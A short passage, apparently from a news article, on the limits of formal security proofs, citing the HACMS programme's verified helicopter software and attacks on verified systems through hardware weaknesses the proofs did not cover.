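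Security proofs usually show that a certain kind of failure is impossible within the model, so the upper bound on its probability there is 0. All the remaining risk comes from errors in the model, the specification or the proof. Ammann cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a manned helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have compromised some formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware, which the proofs did not cover. Ammann plans to extend the models to include the hardware.
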